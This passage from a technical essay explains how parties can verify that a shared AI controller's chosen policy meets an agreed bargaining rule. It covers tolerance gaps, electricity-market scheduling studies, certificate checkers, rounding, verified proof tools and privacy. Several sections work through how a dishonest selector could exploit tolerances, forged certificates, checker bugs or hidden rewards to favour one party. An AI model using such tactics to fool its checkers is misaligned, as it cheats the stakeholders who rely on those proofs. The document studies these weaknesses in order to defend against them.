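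The selector might also publish whichever valid weights look best. The parties can prevent this by asking for the whole range of valid weights. For fast-then-repair, the certificates for weights (2, 3) and (2, 1) establish the two ends. Adding them gives a certificate for weights (4, 4), and other mixtures cover every ratio in between. The selector can also show that the range goes no further, because always slow scores higher when the ratio is below 2/3 and fast-then-run-on scores higher when it is above 2.

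Privacy is a more serious problem. If B knows that the policy is worth 8 to A and that the Nash weights are in the ratio 2:3, it can work out A's fallback. B's gain is 4, so A's must be 6, and A's fallback must be worth 2. B could use that information in the next negotiation. If the selector published only the range of valid ratios, B would learn only that A's fallback was between 2 and 6. The range is enough to prove that the policy is efficient, but not that it is the Nash outcome. To prove that, the parties would have to disclose their fallbacks to someone they trust or keep them hidden cryptographically.

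Keeping the multipliers secret doesn't always protect this information, because anyone who knows the world model, the policy and both parties' rewards can calculate the range without the selector's help.

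## How much freedom a tolerance leaves to the selector

Most of the certificates so far have been exact. For a large model, the selector will often have to stop with a policy that falls a little short of the best proven bound and ask the parties to accept it as good enough. On the shared machine, even a 5% tolerance on the Nash product lets the selector give A anything from 6.66 to 8.14.

### Four kinds of gap

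There are several ways to measure how far a policy is from optimal, and they can disagree.

| Measure | Definition | Even lottery (6, 4) | Always slow (2, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive gap | The most that some allowed policy could add to every party's payoff at once | 0.8 | 0 |
| Multiplicative gap | The largest percentage that some allowed policy could add to every party's gain at once | 20% | 0% |
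| Weighted gap | The policy's shortfall from the highest weighted payoff, here with weights (0.4, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Nash gap | The policy's percentage shortfall from the largest product of gains | 33% | 100% |

A policy is additively or multiplicatively ε-efficient if the corresponding gap is at most ε. With ε = 0, either condition guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

If the weights add up to 1, the additive gap is never larger than the weighted gap, because a policy that gave everyone more than ε extra would raise the weighted payoff by more than ε. When the parties allow lotteries, some set of weights makes the two gaps equal, as they are for the even lottery. A weighted gap of ε means that party i can gain at most ε/wᵢ if no one else loses. For A under the even lottery, this limit is 0.8/0.4 = 2, which is how much A would gain from fast-then-repair.

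Dividing an additive gap by the smallest gain that any party makes under the policy gives an upper limit on the multiplicative gap. Multiplying a multiplicative gap by the largest gain gives an upper limit on the additive gap. Neither conversion is much use if the gains are very unequal.

A small Nash gap implies a small multiplicative gap. If some policy raised both parties' gains by a fraction η, it would multiply their product by (1 + η)², so a Nash gap of 5% means η is at most about 2.6%. A small multiplicative gap does not imply a small Nash gap. For example, the policy Always slow is Pareto-optimal, but A gains nothing from it, so its Nash gap is 100%. A weighted gap does limit the Nash gap if it uses the weights from the Nash test.

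### The square-root effect

With a 5% tolerance, the selector needs a product of gains of at least 0.95 × 24 = 22.8. Fast-then-repair gives gains of 6 and 4. Suppose the selector moves along the edge towards always slow, where g_A + 1.5g_B = 12. If A's gain falls to 6(1 − δ), B's rises to 4(1 + δ), and the product is

24(1 − δ)(1 + δ) = 24(1 − δ²).

A tolerance of ε therefore allows δ = √ε. For a tolerance of 5%, δ is about 0.224, so A's payoff can fall from 8 to 6.66 while B's rises from 4 to 4.89.

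On the edge towards fast-then-run-on, B loses two units for each unit A gains. If A gains x, the product is

(6 + x)(4 − 2x) = 24 − 8x − 2x².

This reaches 22.8 when x is about 0.145, which gives A 8.14 and B 3.71. For small tolerances the x² term is negligible, so x is about 3ε.

One side scales with √ε and the other with ε because the two edges have different slopes. Moving towards always slow lowers A's gain by the same percentage as it raises B's, so the two changes nearly cancel in the product. Moving towards fast-then-run-on, one more unit for A raises A's gain by 17% but cuts B's by 50%.

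| Proof | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal, no tolerance | 2 to 10 | 0 to 8 |
| Nash product within 5% | 6.66 to 8.14 | 3.71 to 4.89 |
| Nash product within 1% | 7.40 to 8.03 | 3.94 to 4.40 |
| Nash product within 0.01% | 7.94 to 8.00 | 4.00 to 4.04 |

Cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100, from 1% to 0.01%, reduces A's largest possible loss only by a factor of ten. The property the selector has to prove matters even more than the tolerance. If it has to prove that the policy is exactly Pareto-optimal, it can still pick any point on the frontier, whereas having to prove that the policy's Nash product is close to the maximum rules out most of the frontier.

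The 5% range is also lopsided. A selector who favours B can take 1.34 from A, but one who favours A can take only 0.29 from B. The range includes the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, worth (6.8, 4.8), so parties who agreed on Nash's rule could receive the outcome of a different rule. A policy worth (7.7, 4) also passes, although fast-then-repair dominates it.

With many parties, a tolerance on the geometric mean of the gains can allow much larger shifts in individual parties' gains. Suppose 100 parties can divide a fixed total gain in any way, so that Nash's rule gives them equal shares. A selector who takes 84% of one party's share and spreads it evenly over the other 99 lowers the geometric mean by just under 1%.

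### Near-optimal schedules in electricity markets

In much of the United States, an independent operator decides which power stations will run the next day. The stations' owners submit their costs and technical limits, and the operator looks for the cheapest schedule that meets the expected demand. This unit commitment problem is a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers, because each station is either on or off. The operator has only a few hours to publish a schedule, so it stops the solver at a time limit or once the gap between the schedule's cost and a lower bound on the optimal cost is small enough. The optimal cost may be higher than this bound, so a schedule may be closer to optimal than its gap suggests, as Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs note in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*.

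When a single utility owned all the stations, a slightly suboptimal schedule only raised its costs slightly, but with separate owners the choice among near-optimal schedules also determines who makes money. Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) raised this problem in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*. They used Lagrangian relaxation, the standard method at the time, to schedule 17 stylised generating units over one week with demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric. Schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual units significantly different profits. Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill, in *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*, attribute the problem to total cost being relatively flat near the optimum, which leaves many schedules to choose from.

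Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, using one day of actual offers from 276 units in New England. Lagrangian relaxation produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more than the optimum. Each of them changed the surplus of at least 109 units, where a unit's surplus is its revenue minus the costs its owner stated. Even after the extra payments that operators make to units that would otherwise run at a loss, every schedule changed some unit's surplus by more than $23,000.

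Newer MIP solvers find schedules with smaller gaps, but this hasn't solved the problem as many people expected it to. It nearly did in a simplified model with the extra payments. In the full model, the solver found 38 suboptimal schedules on its way to the optimum, and the changes in surplus didn't shrink steadily with the gap.

| Schedule, in order found | Gap | Average change in surplus ($/MWh) | Largest change ($/MWh) |
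|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.44 | 3.07 |
| 17 | 0.13% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.06% | 0.20 | 5.61 |
| 34 | 0.001% | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| 38 | under 0.000001% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Two units in the simplified model had submitted identical offers. The optimal schedule treated them the same, but every near-optimal schedule the solver found on the way to it treated them differently.

If these differences were random, they might cancel out over time. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012) tested this in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?* by simulating a year of the New England market with tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. About 100 of the 276 units were unaffected, but others lost their entire annual surplus, and one earned $485,000 instead of $26,000. Another earned $13.9 million with a tolerance of 0.01%, compared with $8.1 million under the optimal schedules.

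Prices cause much of this. One unit lost $234,000 in a day even though its output hardly changed, because a different set of units was running and the price in one hour was $60 per megawatt-hour instead of $502. A shared AI controller that doesn't set prices wouldn't have this problem. But if its policies can't randomise, it also lacks the convexity that the square-root limit requires, so two policies with almost equal Nash products could have very different payoffs.

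These are simulations, and the year-long study reused one day's offers throughout. The differences came from ordinary solver settings and stopping points, and they aren't evidence that any operator has deliberately favoured an owner. But a selector who wanted to favour someone could use the same settings.

Operators still accept near-optimal schedules. PJM, which runs the largest US market, adopted MIP in 2005, and other US operators followed (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018, *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*). Slides from MISO (2020), the operator for much of the central United States, list a tolerance of 0.1% and a time limit of 1,200 seconds for the day-ahead market. A small percentage of cases ended with large gaps. These limits may have changed, because MISO has been replacing its day-ahead software (RTO Insider, *market clearing engine* page).

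A tolerance of 0.1% can be large for a small participant. On the New England day, it would have been about $8,000, nearly a third of the $26,000 surplus that one unit would have earned in a year of optimal schedules. Separate MISO slides on future resources (2020) list the gap as an issue when one program schedules large generators together with small ones and batteries.

### Narrowing the range

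The parties could set a tolerance for each party's gain instead of for the product. Let r_A and r_B be the parties' gains as fractions of their gains at the Nash outcome. The Nash test implies that r_A + r_B is at most 2. If the product is within a fraction ε of the largest possible, r_A × r_B is at least 1 − ε. Together these give r_A(2 − r_A) ≥ 1 − ε, or (r_A − 1)² ≤ ε. The same holds for B, so a proof that the Nash gap is at most ε also proves that each party's gain is within a fraction √ε of its Nash value. With many parties, this bound rises to about √(2ε) when ε is small.

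This guarantee may take a much longer search, because keeping two parties' gains within 1% requires the selector to prove that the product is within 0.01%. The tolerance should also be a percentage of each party's gain, not of its payoff. Otherwise, A could loosen the tolerance from 1% of 8 to 1% of 108 by adding 100 to all its payoffs, including its fallback.

A selector can still give A the top of its range every time. An extra 1% on each of 1,000 similar decisions is worth as much to A as ten more such decisions. Parties who share a system for a long time could set a tighter limit on the running total.

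Strong concavity gives a more general distance bound. An objective is strongly concave if it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some fixed μ > 0. When the achievable set is convex, payoffs at a distance d from the best ones score at least μd²/2 less, so a gap of ε proves that the distance is at most √(2ε/μ). The logarithm of the Nash product is strongly concave when the gains are bounded. No gain on the shared machine exceeds 8, so μ is 1/64, and a 5% tolerance on the product limits the distance to 2.56. This bound is loose, since the largest actual distance is 1.61. The selector can still choose any point within the tolerance.

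A weighted sum has no curvature, so even a gap of zero can leave a whole edge of the triangle to choose from. The parties could add curvature by subtracting a small penalty for distance from a reference point. This changes the objective slightly and lets whoever chooses the reference point influence which policy is selected. With weights (2, 3), choosing (2, 8) as the reference point leads to the always-slow policy, while choosing (8, 4) leads to fast-then-repair.

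### Choosing within the range

Exact optimality doesn't always remove the selector's discretion. In an example from Eldridge and colleagues, the market needs four of five identical power stations. All five ways of leaving one out cost the same, but under standard pricing, the station left out misses a $250 profit.

A tie-breaking rule fixed beforehand can settle this, such as leaving out the station whose name comes last in the alphabet. When only a few options are tied, anyone can check that the operator followed the rule. But the same owner would lose every day unless the rule rotated, and an operator who knew the names beforehand could propose an ordering that favored a friend.

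A rule for choosing among the policies within the tolerance must rank them all, and proving that the chosen policy ranks first is another optimisation problem. The parties could instead agree on a solver, with fixed settings and a fixed order of inputs, and accept whatever policy it returns. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the run to verify that the selector followed the procedure, but this wouldn't show whether the selector had tried many settings before proposing one. Sioshansi and colleagues obtained their eleven schedules from a single algorithm by adjusting how quickly its step size changed. The parties should therefore fix the settings before anyone knows the inputs.

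The parties could also agree on a second-stage objective, such as maximizing the smaller of the two gains among policies within 5% of the best Nash product. On the shared machine, this selects (6.8, 4.8). The selector needs one certificate for the product and another proving that no policy gives both parties a gain above 4.8. If the second certificate is exact, the two together leave the selector no choice of payoffs. But a 5% tolerance is so wide that the second objective in effect replaces Nash's rule with the egalitarian one. A 1% tolerance gives (7.4, 4.4), which is closer to what the parties first agreed.

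A selector could exploit this method by searching badly in the first stage. If the 5% is measured from the best policy found, a selector who reports a best product of 22.8 can choose a policy with a product as low as 21.66. Measuring from the proven upper limit prevents this, but if that limit is loose, the selector may not find any policy that qualifies.

A public random seed works well when the tied options are interchangeable. If a draw decided which of the five power stations to leave out, each would miss $50 a day on average. To prove that it didn't make the final choice, the selector has to publish the list of candidates before the draw and use a seed from a source that neither it nor any party controls.

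Randomising between unlike policies can produce a result that isn't Pareto-optimal. An even lottery between the two ends of the 5% range gives A about 7.40 and B about 4.30 on average, although B could get 4.40 without A getting less. The selector also still chooses which candidates are on the list, so if 99 of the 100 favour A, a fair draw will probably favour A too.

### Challenges and payments

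The parties could also have the right to submit a better policy. If the checker confirmed that a submitted policy had a larger Nash product, this would prove that the installed policy wasn't optimal, and the selector would have to adopt the better one. The absence of challenges would prove little, because a challenger needs the world model, everyone's rewards and enough computing power to find an improvement before the deadline. The selector could make this harder by releasing the data late.

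Electricity markets may have a legal version of this right. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) suggest that an owner who learned that a cheaper schedule would have paid it more could argue that the operator's choice was "arbitrary and capricious". Nobody had yet made this argument in legal proceedings, and they say this may be because the claims would be weak or because owners don't know what they would have earned.

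Challengers also have their own interests. If the selector installs a policy worth (6.66, 4.89), A can submit one worth almost (8.14, 3.71) with a slightly larger product, and B can reply with a policy close to the original. Each challenge raises the product, but possibly by so little that the exchange continues until the deadline, and whoever moves last does best. Requiring each challenge to raise the product by at least 0.1% would shorten the exchange but bring back a tolerance of 0.1%, which is enough to leave A with 7.81 instead of 8.

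Where the parties can pay one another, they can instead make the selector's choice matter less. In the example with five stations, a more expensive station supplies the last of the demand and sets the price at $25 per megawatt-hour. The identical stations have costs of $15, so each makes a profit if it is chosen. Eldridge and colleagues also calculate prices from a relaxed model in which stations can be partly on. The price is then $15, and a station makes no profit whether or not it runs.

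They prove a limit on how much money the choice of schedule can move when prices come from such a relaxation. Relative to the optimal schedule, the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in the consumers' surplus add up to at most twice the proven gap plus four times the difference between the schedule's cost and the relaxed model's cost. In tests on schedules within 0.1% of optimal, the money moved under standard pricing averaged 10.1% of the system's cost in a set of small test cases and 0.8% in cases based on PJM. With prices from a tight relaxation, these averages fell to 0.12% and 0.01%.

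The relaxation has to be close to the original problem, and a close one can be hard to find. A looser relaxation moved 2.28% in the small cases. The limit also applies to the total shift, so a selector could still concentrate what remains on one party. But when less money depends on the choice, the parties have less reason to manipulate it. In the five-station example, Eldridge and colleagues calculate that standard pricing encourages strategic bidding that raises the expected cost by 1.4%, while the relaxed prices encourage none.

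## The checker and what must be trusted

A proven limit on the selector's freedom protects the parties only if the checker that accepts the proof is correct. The checker is also a program, so it can have bugs.

### Input, output and witness

McConnell and colleagues describe a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input x and returns an output y with a certificate w, which they call a witness. The checker reads all three, and whenever it accepts them, y must be a correct output for x. For a shared AI system, x contains the world model, everyone's rewards, the disagreement point and the agreed rule. The policy is y, and w consists of the stated payoffs, weights and value functions.

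The checker should be simple enough that someone can write a version others can trust, perhaps in a different programming language. McConnell and colleagues also want users to understand why w proves the claim. The Bellman inequalities make this easy, because the proof that they bound every policy's payoff takes only a paragraph.

If the checker rejects a policy, the policy may still be optimal, because the fault could be in w. The parties learn only that the selector hasn't proved its claim.

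A checker can test every policy the selector submits, whereas ordinary testing covers only inputs whose right answer is already known. Mehlhorn and Näher found a bug in the part of LEDA, their library of algorithms, that tests whether a network can be drawn without crossing links. They then decided that such libraries should be designed to issue certificates. Alkassar, Böhme, Mehlhorn and Rizkallah later formally proved that several of LEDA's checkers are correct.

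### Five steps

Suppose the parties agreed on Nash's rule and the selector submits fast-then-repair.

| Step | What the checker does | Result for fast-then-repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the model | Confirms that each action's probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the discount factor is at least 0 and below 1 | 2 states, 4 state–action pairs, discount factor 1/2 |
| 2. Evaluate the policy | Confirms the equations that link each party's stated payoffs in different states | (8, 4) from "normal", (4, 8) from "worn" |
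| 3. Test the dual inequalities | Tests one Bellman inequality for each state and action | all four hold for weights (1/6, 1/4) and h = (7/3, 8/3) |
| 4. Compare the two numbers | Compares h at the starting state with the policy's weighted payoff | both are 7/3 |
| 5. Confirm the rule's conditions | Confirms that every gain is positive and every weight is 1 divided by the gain | gains of 6 and 4 |

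Every step matters. For example, with weights (2, 3), the policy "always slow" passes the first four steps, although A gains nothing from it. Only the last step shows that it isn't the Nash outcome.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the checker repeats steps 2 to 4 for each party's ideal value, and in step 5 it compares the fraction of the ideal gain that each party receives.

Suppose there are n parties and the model has S states, A actions in each state, and at most K possible next states for each action. Step 2 takes about nSK multiplications for a deterministic policy, and up to A times as many for a randomised one. Step 3 takes about nSA multiplications to weight the rewards and SAK to average h over the next states. With 10,000 states, 5 actions, 10 next states and 10 parties, checking a deterministic policy takes about 2 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in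 a fraction of a second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes about 11 times as many, because of the ten ideal values.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves a similar result for dual bounds in general. The checking time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients in the constraints and to the length of the fractions. The fractions can become long in large models because an exact value function must satisfy one equation per state, so the number of digits in each value can grow in proportion to the number of states. The selector can avoid long fractions by rounding.

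### Rounding

Suppose the weights are (2, 3) and a solver returns h(normal) = 28 and h(worn) = 31.9 instead of 32. The inequality for "repair" fails by 0.1, because its right side is 18 + 14 = 32. The correction described earlier adds δ/(1 − γ) to every value, where δ is the largest violation. In this case it adds 0.2, which raises h(normal) to a valid bound of 28.2.

Rounding every value up isn't a safe alternative. If h(worn) were 32.1, the inequality for "repair" would hold, but the one for "fast" would fail, because 12 + 16.05 is more than 28. Raising one state's value makes the inequalities harder to satisfy in the states that lead to it.

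The correction is usually small. If the selector rounds an exact value function to six decimal places, no value changes by more than 0.0000005, so no inequality fails by more than 0.000001. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, the correction is at most 0.0001.

The policy's stated payoffs may be rounded too. If they satisfy the equations in step 2 to within δ, each is within δ/(1 − γ) of the true payoff. For Nash's rule, the checker can keep weights calculated from rounded gains, because any positive weights give a valid upper limit on the product of gains. It then compares this limit with the smallest product the true gains could have.

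The checker's arithmetic can also be wrong. Computers normally store numbers in binary with about 16 significant digits, so they can't represent even 0.1 exactly, and rounding errors might make the checker overlook a tiny violation. Calculating with exact fractions prevents this. A faster method is directed rounding, which rounds every intermediate result in the direction that makes the violation look larger. This ensures that the checker never adds too little to h, though it may add slightly too much.

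In 2004, Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina used directed rounding to obtain safe bounds for linear programs in general. Their method takes a solver's approximate multipliers, measures how far they violate the dual constraints, and uses known limits on the variables to calculate how much the violations could affect the bound. In an MDP, the variables form an occupancy measure, whose entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying this total by the largest violation, δ, gives δ/(1 − γ), the same correction as before.

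SCIP, an open-source solver for mixed-integer programs, uses both approaches in its exact mode. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that this mode first tries safe bounds that are quick to compute, and calls an exact linear-programming solver when they fail and at certain points in the search. In tests with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 instances, compared with 342 for the default mode. It took roughly ten times as long, partly because it lacks many of the default mode's features and must close the optimality gap completely. A selector with an agreed tolerance could stop earlier.

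### Checkers with proofs of their own

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. People can use one to prove that a checker never accepts a false claim. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) does this for a checker of claims about MDPs, using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which then generated the checker's code. The checker calculates with exact fractions.

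Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to the model checker Storm and tested it on several hundred benchmark problems. Two methods, one exact and one approximate, together produced valid certificates for about 90% of the problems within 15 minutes per run. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic produced many invalid certificates. Directed rounding reduced the number, as did averaging each new estimate with the previous one. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code while they were writing it.

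| Number of states | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to about 100,000 | Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute, and the verified checker needed a few seconds. |
| Up to about 1 million | The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds. |
| More than 10 million | Storm usually ran out of time before it produced a certificate. |

These certificates cover one objective without discounting, but they could still be used for much of the checking of a bargained policy. A weighted payoff is a single objective, and a chance of shutdown after each step can replace discounting, as it did for the Farkas certificates. The verified checker could then confirm the limit in step 3 and, one party at a time, the payoffs in step 2. Somebody would still have to write the translation and the remaining steps, and prove them correct.

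A verified checker may be slower than an unverified one. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) compares one of each for programs that count the solutions of a logical formula. On the 76 problems that took the unverified checker more than a tenth of a second, the verified one was typically about 3.5 times slower. The ratio stayed about the same for larger proofs.

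### When policies may not randomise

If the parties forbid lotteries, one value function may not close the gap, and the proof then has to divide the policies into cases. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a certificate format for such proofs about mixed-integer programs. A VIPR certificate is a list of statements, and the checker confirms each one from those before it.

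Earlier, we proved that always medium minimises a Chebyshev distance by considering separately the policies that go fast and those that don't. Let z be 1 if a policy goes fast in "normal" and 0 if it doesn't. In VIPR's style, the proof looks like this:

| Line | Statement | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ≤ 0 | assumption |
| 2 | distance ≥ 1 | weighted sum of the model's constraints and line 1 |
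| 3 | z ≥ 1 | assumption |
| 4 | distance ≥ 5/3 | weighted sum of the model's constraints and line 3 |
| 5 | distance ≥ 1 | z is a whole number, so line 1 or line 3 must hold, and the distance is at least 1 either way |

VIPR also has a rounding rule. For example, if a whole number is at least 1/4, it must be at least 1. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that it is realistic to produce a certificate for each solved problem, but not to formally prove the whole solver correct, because the code is too large and complex.

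Even a simple format can have a faulty checker. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a forged certificate that VIPR's reference checker accepted. The problem was to maximise x₁ + x₂, with each variable either 0 or 1. The maximum is 2, but the certificate claimed it was 1. It listed the solution (0, 1), which proves that the maximum is at least 1, but used it to conclude that the maximum was at most 1. If the variables recorded whether each of two servers was in use, a selector could have certified as optimal a schedule that left one idle.

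Wood and colleagues think an established solver is unlikely to produce such a certificate. That is less reassuring if the selector has an interest in the result, because it can write the certificate by hand. Wood and colleagues also changed a memory-management field in a valid certificate, and the reference checker failed to validate it.

They solved this by defining precisely what makes a certificate valid and expressing the definition as a logical formula. They proved that the formula is equivalent to the definition, using about 130 lemmas in the verification system Why3. Their own checker, about 4,500 lines of C++, turns a certificate into this formula and passes it to a general-purpose logic solver. The proof covers the formula but not the C++ code that writes it. The checker rejected the forgeries and accepted all 106 certificates from an earlier set of tests. Even with many processors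 in parallel, it typically took 80 to 105 seconds, compared with 20 to 40 for the reference checker.

CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists a formally verified checker for the same format, but a selector also needs a solver that writes complete certificates. Solvers usually simplify a problem before solving it, and *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* explains that SCIP's certificate proves optimality only for the simplified problem. A separate check tests whether the solution is allowed in the original problem. If the simplification wrongly removed a better policy, the certificate wouldn't reveal it. According to SCIP's documentation, the certificates are also incomplete when the solver uses cutting planes, extra constraints that speed up the search. SCIP uses them by default.

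### Proving that the translation is right

A solver and its checker may both work on a translated version of the parties' problem, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct proof irrelevant. Nash's rule, for example, involves logarithms, which many solvers for convex problems accept only after a change of variables and constraints. Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad developed a tool for such translations in Lean, another proof assistant. The user states the original problem, and the tool proves that a solution of the translated problem gives a solution of the original. The tool doesn't verify the external solver's numerical answer, so the parties would still need a certificate for that.

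*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) combines a verified translation of the problem into constraints with a verified proof checker. It covers problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, and it reads proofs in VeriPB, the format Jabs and colleagues used for their proofs of Pareto optimality. Szeider proved the checker correct in Lean and runs it as compiled code, which lets it handle proofs with tens of thousands of steps. Because Lean also contains a proof that the constraints express the original problem, the result is a theorem about that problem, which Lean can use in further proofs. A selector could, in principle, prove optimality this way and then derive the bargaining claim from it.

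Another set of tools for VeriPB already includes a formally verified checker outside Lean. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) cites it as evidence that certified optimisation is a solved problem. This is fair for the proof techniques, but developers would still have to adapt them to MDPs and bargaining rules.

### What the parties still have to trust

A programmer could implement the five steps in a few hundred lines of code, given a library for exact fractions. The parties would still have to trust several things besides that code.

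| Trusted item | What might go wrong | Result on the shared machine |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the model and rewards | Someone enters B's reward for a repair as 0.6 instead of 6. | The even lottery worth (6, 4) passes as the Nash outcome. |
| Parser, which reads the file | It drops the last line, which describes "run on". | A policy worth about (6, 5.33) passes as the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. |
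| Proof kernel and compiler | A bug lets through a false theorem or faulty machine code. | A false claim could pass. |
| Hardware | The processor makes an arithmetic error. | A false claim could pass. |
| Match between the certified policy and the deployed code | The policy should go fast with probability 8/11, but the code uses a fair coin. | A gets 5.6 instead of 6.8. |

The proof kernel is the small core of a proof assistant that decides whether each step is valid. A bug in it could let someone prove a false theorem about the checker. The compiler must also be trusted because it turns the checker into machine code. Chatterjee and colleagues generated their checker in Standard ML, so its users rely on a Standard ML compiler. Szeider's method relies on Lean's compiler. CakeML reduces the risk of a compiler bug because its developers proved its compiler correct.

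McConnell and colleagues note that, strictly, a complete proof would also have to cover the processor and the operating system. The parties can get much of the benefit with less work by having different people write checkers in different languages and running them on different kinds of machine. A false claim would then pass only if every checker wrongly accepted it. One reason *Verifying Integer Programming Results* gives for keeping the format simple is that it makes independent checkers easy to write.

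Independent checkers don't help if they all read the same wrong number. In the table's first row, the misplaced decimal point makes fast-then-repair look worth only (8, 0.4), so every correct checker would accept the even lottery. The parties have to check each reward in the file against what they agreed. For a large model, a program usually generates the file from a shorter description, and the parties have to trust that program too. In the work by Chatterjee and colleagues, neither this step nor the parser has a proof of correctness.

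If h is a neural network or a formula, the parties must also trust the program that proves the inequalities for every state, unless that program produces its own certificates.

The last row of the table covers what happens after the checker has finished. If the policy is a table of actions, the controller can look up its actions in the same file the checker read. If the policy is a neural network, somebody has to show that the network chooses the certified action in every state. A randomised policy also needs a reliable source of random numbers, and the parties might need to watch many steps before noticing a biased one.

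Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that people can control even a very powerful AI by requiring proofs, because checking proofs takes little computation on inexpensive, reliable hardware and no AI can prove a false theorem. The running times above support the claim about computation. But a dishonest selector can cheat without proving a false theorem if the checker has a bug, as the forged VIPR certificate showed, or if the model contains an error.

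Tegmark and Omohundro address part of this by proposing that the hardware and operating system also meet formal specifications, and that the hardware refuse to run code without a proof. This would help ensure that the deployed code matches the certified policy, but it would take a lot of work. They say seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof, took "gargantuan effort" to create, though they expect AI to make such work much faster. They would leave the specification to people, with AI assistance. I think the parties should spend most of their time on the specification, because a verified checker and better hardware can't detect that it values a repair at 0.6 to B when the correct value is 6.

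## What a stakeholder needs in order to check alone

B knows what a repair is worth to it, so it can catch a wrong figure for its own repairs, but it can catch the same mistake in A's rewards only if it knows what A wants. What B can confirm with its own computer therefore depends on the claim and on how much A discloses.

### What B needs for each claim

| Claim | From the selector | From B's own records | From A |
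|---|---|---|---|
| B's floor holds | world model, policy | rewards, floor | nothing |
| Pareto-optimal | the same, plus the allowed policies, the weights and h | rewards | rewards |
| Nash outcome | the same as for Pareto optimality | rewards, fallback | rewards, fallback |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | the same, plus a policy and a value function for each ideal value | rewards, fallback | rewards, fallback |
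| Egalitarian outcome | the same as for Pareto optimality | rewards, fallback | rewards and fallback, on a common scale |

With many parties, B can check Pareto optimality without seeing each party's rewards separately. The Bellman inequalities use only the weighted total of everyone's rewards for each action, so the other parties could reveal just their combined part of that total.

Parties can do most of the check for Nash's rule in the same way. Suppose everybody can see from such totals that no policy's weighted gains add up to more than n, the number of parties. Each party then privately multiplies its own gain by its weight. If no party's result is below 1, every result must be exactly 1, because the total can't exceed n, and the policy passes the Nash test. A party whose result is below 1 has reason to object. For example, if the selector installs the 80:20 lottery but publishes fast-then-repair's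 weights, 1/6 and 1/4, A's result is 4.8/6 = 0.8.

With only two parties, this gives very little privacy, because B can subtract its own share from the total to find the other party's. Someone also has to show that the totals are right.

### When A's rewards are hidden

Suppose the selector installs fast-then-repair and publishes the weights (2, 3), with h(normal) = 28 and h(worn) = 32, but keeps A's rewards secret. B can confirm that it will receive 4, that its floor of 0 is met, and that no policy could give it more than 8. But B can't test any of the Bellman inequalities, because each contains one of A's rewards. It can only work out what those rewards would have to be for the inequalities to hold.

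| Action | What B can calculate | A's reward must be | A's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | (28 − 0 − 16)/2 | at most 6 | 6 |
| slow | (28 − 12 − 14)/2 | at most 1 | 1 |
| repair | (32 − 18 − 14)/2 | at most 0 | 0 |
| run on | (32 − 0 − 16)/2 | at most 8 | 4 |

The selector also claims that the policy reaches the limit of 28, so the two actions it takes can't have any slack. If the claim is true, A's rewards for "fast" and "repair" are exactly 6 and 0. The certificate therefore reveals two of A's secret rewards without letting B confirm the claim.

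A dishonest selector could exploit this. Suppose it installs the even lottery between always slow and fast-then-run-on, worth (6, 4), and publishes the weights (1, 1) with h(normal) = 10 and h(worn) = 8. With the true rewards, the inequality for "repair" fails, because 0 + 6 + 5 = 11 is more than 8. But it would hold if A's reward for each repair were −3, and B can't rule that out without knowing A's rewards. If B's rewards are secret too, A has the same problem, because the inequality would also hold if B's reward for a repair were only 3. A and B could detect the lie only by sharing their rewards with each other.

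B can verify that one policy, always slow, is Pareto-optimal without knowing A's rewards. That policy gives B 8, and any policy that behaves differently gives B less.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

To make a cryptographic commitment, stakeholder A puts its rewards and a random number through a public formula and publishes the result. Nobody can work out the rewards from the result, and A can't later claim to have used different ones. The forged certificate would then fail, because the selector would have to use the reward that A committed to for "repair", which is 0. A has to make the commitment itself, since a selector who made it on A's behalf could commit to −3.

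In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some commitment schemes let anyone add sealed numbers without opening them. If the weights and h are public, B can combine the sealed rewards into a sealed value for each action's slack, and the selector only has to prove that this value isn't negative. But public weights and a public h can reveal A's rewards, as we just saw, so the selector would have to seal the weights and h too, and then prove statements about products of secret numbers, which takes more work.

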